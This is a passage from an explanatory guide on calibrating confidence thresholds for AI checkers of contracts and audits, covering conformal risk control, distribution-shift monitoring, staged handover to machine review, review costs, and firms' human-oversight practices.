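4. Starting with the strictest threshold, the firm counts the contracts that the gate would release and the errors among them. It then calculates the upper bound, which is the highest error rate that would still produce so few errors with a probability of at least δ.
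5. If the bound is no higher than α, the firm tries a more lenient threshold. At the first failure it stops and uses the last threshold that passed.

Suppose the firm accepts an error rate of 2% and a 10% risk that the calibration fails. With 500 labelled contracts, the results might be:

| Confidence threshold | Released | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
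| 0.99 | 150 | 0 | 0% | 1.5% | Pass |
| 0.95 | 300 | 2 | 0.7% | 1.8% | Pass |
| 0.90 | 400 | 5 | 1.25% | 2.3% | Fail, so stop |

The firm would use 0.95, even though the observed error rate at 0.90 was also below 2%. This caution made a large difference when Jung and colleagues aimed for 90% agreement with people on which of two summaries was better. Their method met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 runs. Choosing GPT-4's threshold from the observed error rate alone met it in 47.5%, and trusting GPT-4's stated confidence met it in 42.0%. However, their method left 44% of the comparisons undecided. To save money, it also used cheaper models first and GPT-4 only when their confidence scores were too low. These models are old, but the statistical argument doesn't depend on the model.

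This method guarantees that at least 90% of calibrations produce a gate whose true error rate is within the limit, but not that any particular payment term is right. The error rate measures disagreement with the people who supplied the answers, so the guarantee can't protect the firm from a mistake those people share with the model.

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) uses a more lenient test, which requires the number of errors to be at least one below what the target rate would allow. With 400 contracts released and a 2% target, that permits seven errors, so the 0.90 threshold would pass. In the paper's experiments with a 10% target, the average error rate was between 9.7% and 9.9%. But the test guarantees the target rate only on average over many calibrations, and a firm usually has just one. In *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, a gate with a similar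 average guarantee and a 10% limit had a mean error rate of 9.6% but exceeded the limit in 47.5% of the test splits.

Some targets require a lot of human review whatever the method. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, shows that if a share μ of outputs is wrong and the limit α is lower, a gate has to hold back at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

If 5% of the contracts are wrong and the limit is 1%, a gate must flag at least 41 contracts, or about 4%. Flagging 41 is enough only if all of them are wrong. The checker in the example flags 58 and still leaves the error rate above the limit, because only 20 of those are wrong.

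### When the guarantee lapses

All these methods assume that new work resembles the labelled cases. Jung and colleagues found that their method still worked after a modest change, when the judges assessed answers from models that were not in the calibration set. Larger changes can make it fail. Kotte applied calibrated thresholds to different datasets where the models' error rate was above the target, and 14 of the 16 cases exceeded the limit. A firm should therefore recalibrate before using the tool on a new type of contract.

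The labelled cases may also contain less information than you would expect from their number. In *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, fields from the same receipt tended to be wrong together, which roughly halved the effective sample. The strictest version of the gate accounted for this and released only 6% of the fields, compared with 32% for the practical version. Using the same data to build the confidence score and set the threshold was a worse mistake, and pushed the error rate over the limit in 95% of splits. The practical version may have been too cautious, though. People who audited its released fields found only 1.3% wrong, because the automatic labels used for calibration had counted some right answers as errors.

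A guarantee on the overall error rate doesn't protect each group. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, found that after the mix of questions changed, a single threshold exceeded its error limit in up to 47% of trials. With a separate threshold for each group, two of the three models stayed within the limit in all 500 trials on one test, but the share of questions the models answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. The groups were topics and difficulty levels, not people, but the same problem arises when the tool makes mistakes more often on some clients' files than on others'.

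Monitoring can reveal some of these changes without new labels. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared the mix of answers in the latest 50 items with the usual mix. This test detected 95% to 99% of changes in how common each right answer was. Detectors based on confidence missed these changes. For the contracts, a sudden rise in the share of 60-day terms would raise an alarm. After an alarm, the *SHIFT-JEV* system uses a stricter threshold until someone has labelled new cases. This is only a precaution, since Saeed and colleagues say no guarantee is possible for kinds of change the system hasn't seen. *ConformalGuard* (2026) also notes that monitoring can warn of a change but does not restore the guarantee.

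### Handing over the work in stages

A firm can delegate checking to machines in three stages, using the evidence from each stage to decide how much to delegate in the next.

| Stage | Who does what | Evidence needed to move on | What triggers a return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel running | People do all the work without seeing the tool's output | Acceptable error, detection and corruption rates on several hundred items, including planted omissions | The tool hasn't replaced any human work yet |
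| Full review | The tool goes first, and a person checks every output against the source | An upper bound on errors among passed outputs that is below the firm's limit, for each main type of work and group of clients | A new model, prompt or type of document, or reviewers who miss known errors |
| Sampled review | People read flagged items, high-consequence items and a random sample of the rest | Samples that stay within the limit | Too many errors in a sample, a monitoring alarm, a serious error reported by a client or an untested update |

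Parallel running resembles the limited releases in the FRC's guidance. It is expensive, but the firm can also use the human answers to calibrate the gate. Full review may provide weaker evidence, because reviewers who have seen the tool's answer may accept its mistakes, so a second person should read some of the files without seeing that answer.

A firm needs strong results before it moves to sampled review. If its limit is 2%, it can be 95% confident that the limit holds only if a random sample of 300 passed contracts contains no more than one error. The workflow in the contract example would average between nine and ten errors in such a sample, so it should stay under full review until the firm improves the check.

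When a trigger occurs, the firm should return to full review for the affected type of work and recheck what it has released since the last satisfactory sample. If a new model caused the problem, the firm should also put the tool back into parallel running.

Crowe, an accounting firm, gives similar advice in *AI for ICFR*, its guidance on controls over financial reporting. It suggests that firms reduce human involvement only where they understand the tool's performance well and monitor it effectively. This is professional judgement, not the result of a trial, but it has a precedent. In The Trusted Professional's *Firms Report on Who Their ‘Humans in the Loop’ Are*, the accounting professor David Wood recalls that accountants recalculated computers' results by hand until they trusted them. However, a program that adds correctly will keep doing so, whereas a model's performance can change with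 an update or a new kind of document.

### What the reviews cost

The table below shows the options for the 1,000 contracts at 20 minutes per contract, assuming that the reviewer notices every error in the contracts they read.

| What people read | Contracts | Hours | Wrong terms still released, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged contracts only | 58 | 19 | 30 |
| Flagged contracts and 47 others at random | 105 | 35 | 28.5 |
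| Flagged contracts and 300 others at random | 358 | 119 | 20.4 |
| All contracts | 1,000 | 333 | 0 |

Reading the flagged contracts takes about an hour for each error found. Reading the unflagged ones takes about ten and a half hours per error, because only one in 31 is wrong. Reading a random sample of them is therefore a poor way to correct errors, but it helps the firm judge whether the rest are safe to release. A usable estimate of their error rate requires reading 300 instead of 47, which takes another 84 hours.

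The firm can use the same figure to decide when to read everything. If a wrong payment term costs the firm more than ten and a half hours of a reviewer's time does, full review pays for itself. If it costs less, the firm would do better to add another external check. The invoice comparison described earlier found an error for about every half hour of human review.

Calibration also takes time. Labelling 500 contracts takes 167 hours. In the calibration example, the gate then releases 60% of new contracts, so people still have to read 400 of the next 1,000, which takes 133 hours. The total is 300 hours, only 33 fewer than reading all 1,000. Later batches save much more time, provided the work and the model stay the same.

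### What firms say they do

The largest accounting firms have moved beyond trials of AI in auditing. According to AB magazine's *Audit's not-so-secret agents*, EY gave AI agents part of its work on journal entries in April 2026 and expects agents to support every stage of an audit by 2028. KPMG and Deloitte have also built agents, and PwC says it will have an AI-integrated process covering the whole audit ready for 2026 audits.

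Firms nearly always name human review as their safeguard. Cohn (2026) reported in September, in *PwC puts guardrails on AI in audit with human oversight*, that PwC was expanding its use of AI while keeping controls on it. Accounting Times' *PwC Australia rolls out pilot program for AI-assisted full audits* (2025) describes agents that assess risks, plan the audit and test balances, with auditors kept "in the loop" to make decisions. On *What if controls testing could be done*, a product page for internal auditors, PwC promises human oversight at each stage, documented AI reasoning and 30% to 40% less effort. Documented reasoning is less useful if a model writes it, as is any record a workflow keeps of its own checks.

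In 2024, KPMG and RSM told Accounting Today that people had to review all AI output used in their business or sent to clients, as The Trusted Professional reported. Wood warned in the same article that people given a routine task tend to "click and click" without thinking. KPMG's withdrawn report on customer service suggests that the warning was justified, because the review policy did not stop its publication, whatever AI's role in the report was.

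Independent evidence that these controls work is hard to find. None of these accounts gives a detection rate or a residual error rate. IT Brief UK's *Audit firms embed AI while tightening validation controls* (2026) reports a survey of more than 1,000 audit and accounting professionals in which 53% agreed that AI tools can improve audit quality. But the survey measured opinions, and an audit software company sponsored it. Outside assurance could help, but Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* reports that the field has no comprehensive framework and that assessors often have to supplement existing criteria. For now, a client who wants evidence could ask the firm for its latest sample results.

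### Small firms and the limits of full review

A small firm often can't justify the work of calibration. In the example, the firm saves an average of 12 minutes of review on each new contract, so it recovers the 167 hours spent on labelling only after about 830 contracts. A firm with 100 contracts a year can read them all in 33 hours. It can still use AI for the first version, run simple external checks and start a fresh conversation for the review without a statistician, but its staff should keep reading the contracts. A vendor's test results may help the firm choose a product, but they don't replace a test on its own files.

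Another objection is that full human review also misses errors, so it is unfair to hold AI to a higher standard. If the reviewer notices only 70% of errors, reading all 1,000 contracts leaves 15 wrong terms, while reading the flagged contracts and 300 others leaves about 29. Full review takes almost three times as long, though, and a firm could reasonably decide that the difference isn't worth the extra 214 hours. With a better checker, delegated checking could be better. The firm should compare the two using measured error rates for both the checker and its own reviewers.

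### A legal brief and a hiring shortlist

For a legal brief, software can first confirm that every cited case exists and contains the quoted words. An AI checker in a fresh conversation then reads each case and assesses whether it supports the argument. A lawyer should still read every cited case, because one false citation can lead to sanctions and a filing is hard to take back. Reading 30 cases at 20 minutes each takes ten hours. The control point comes just before filing, and the named person is the lawyer who signs. If a citation changes after that point, it goes through the checks again.

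When recruiters check a hiring shortlist, their sample should include candidates the tool rejected. Otherwise, they will never see the qualified people it left out. Recruiters should assess the sampled files before seeing the tool's score, and the firm should compare rejection rates and errors between groups. Software can verify a professional licence, but few other parts of the decision can be checked against an external source. The firm should schedule the recruiters' review before rejection letters go out, while they can still put someone back on the list.
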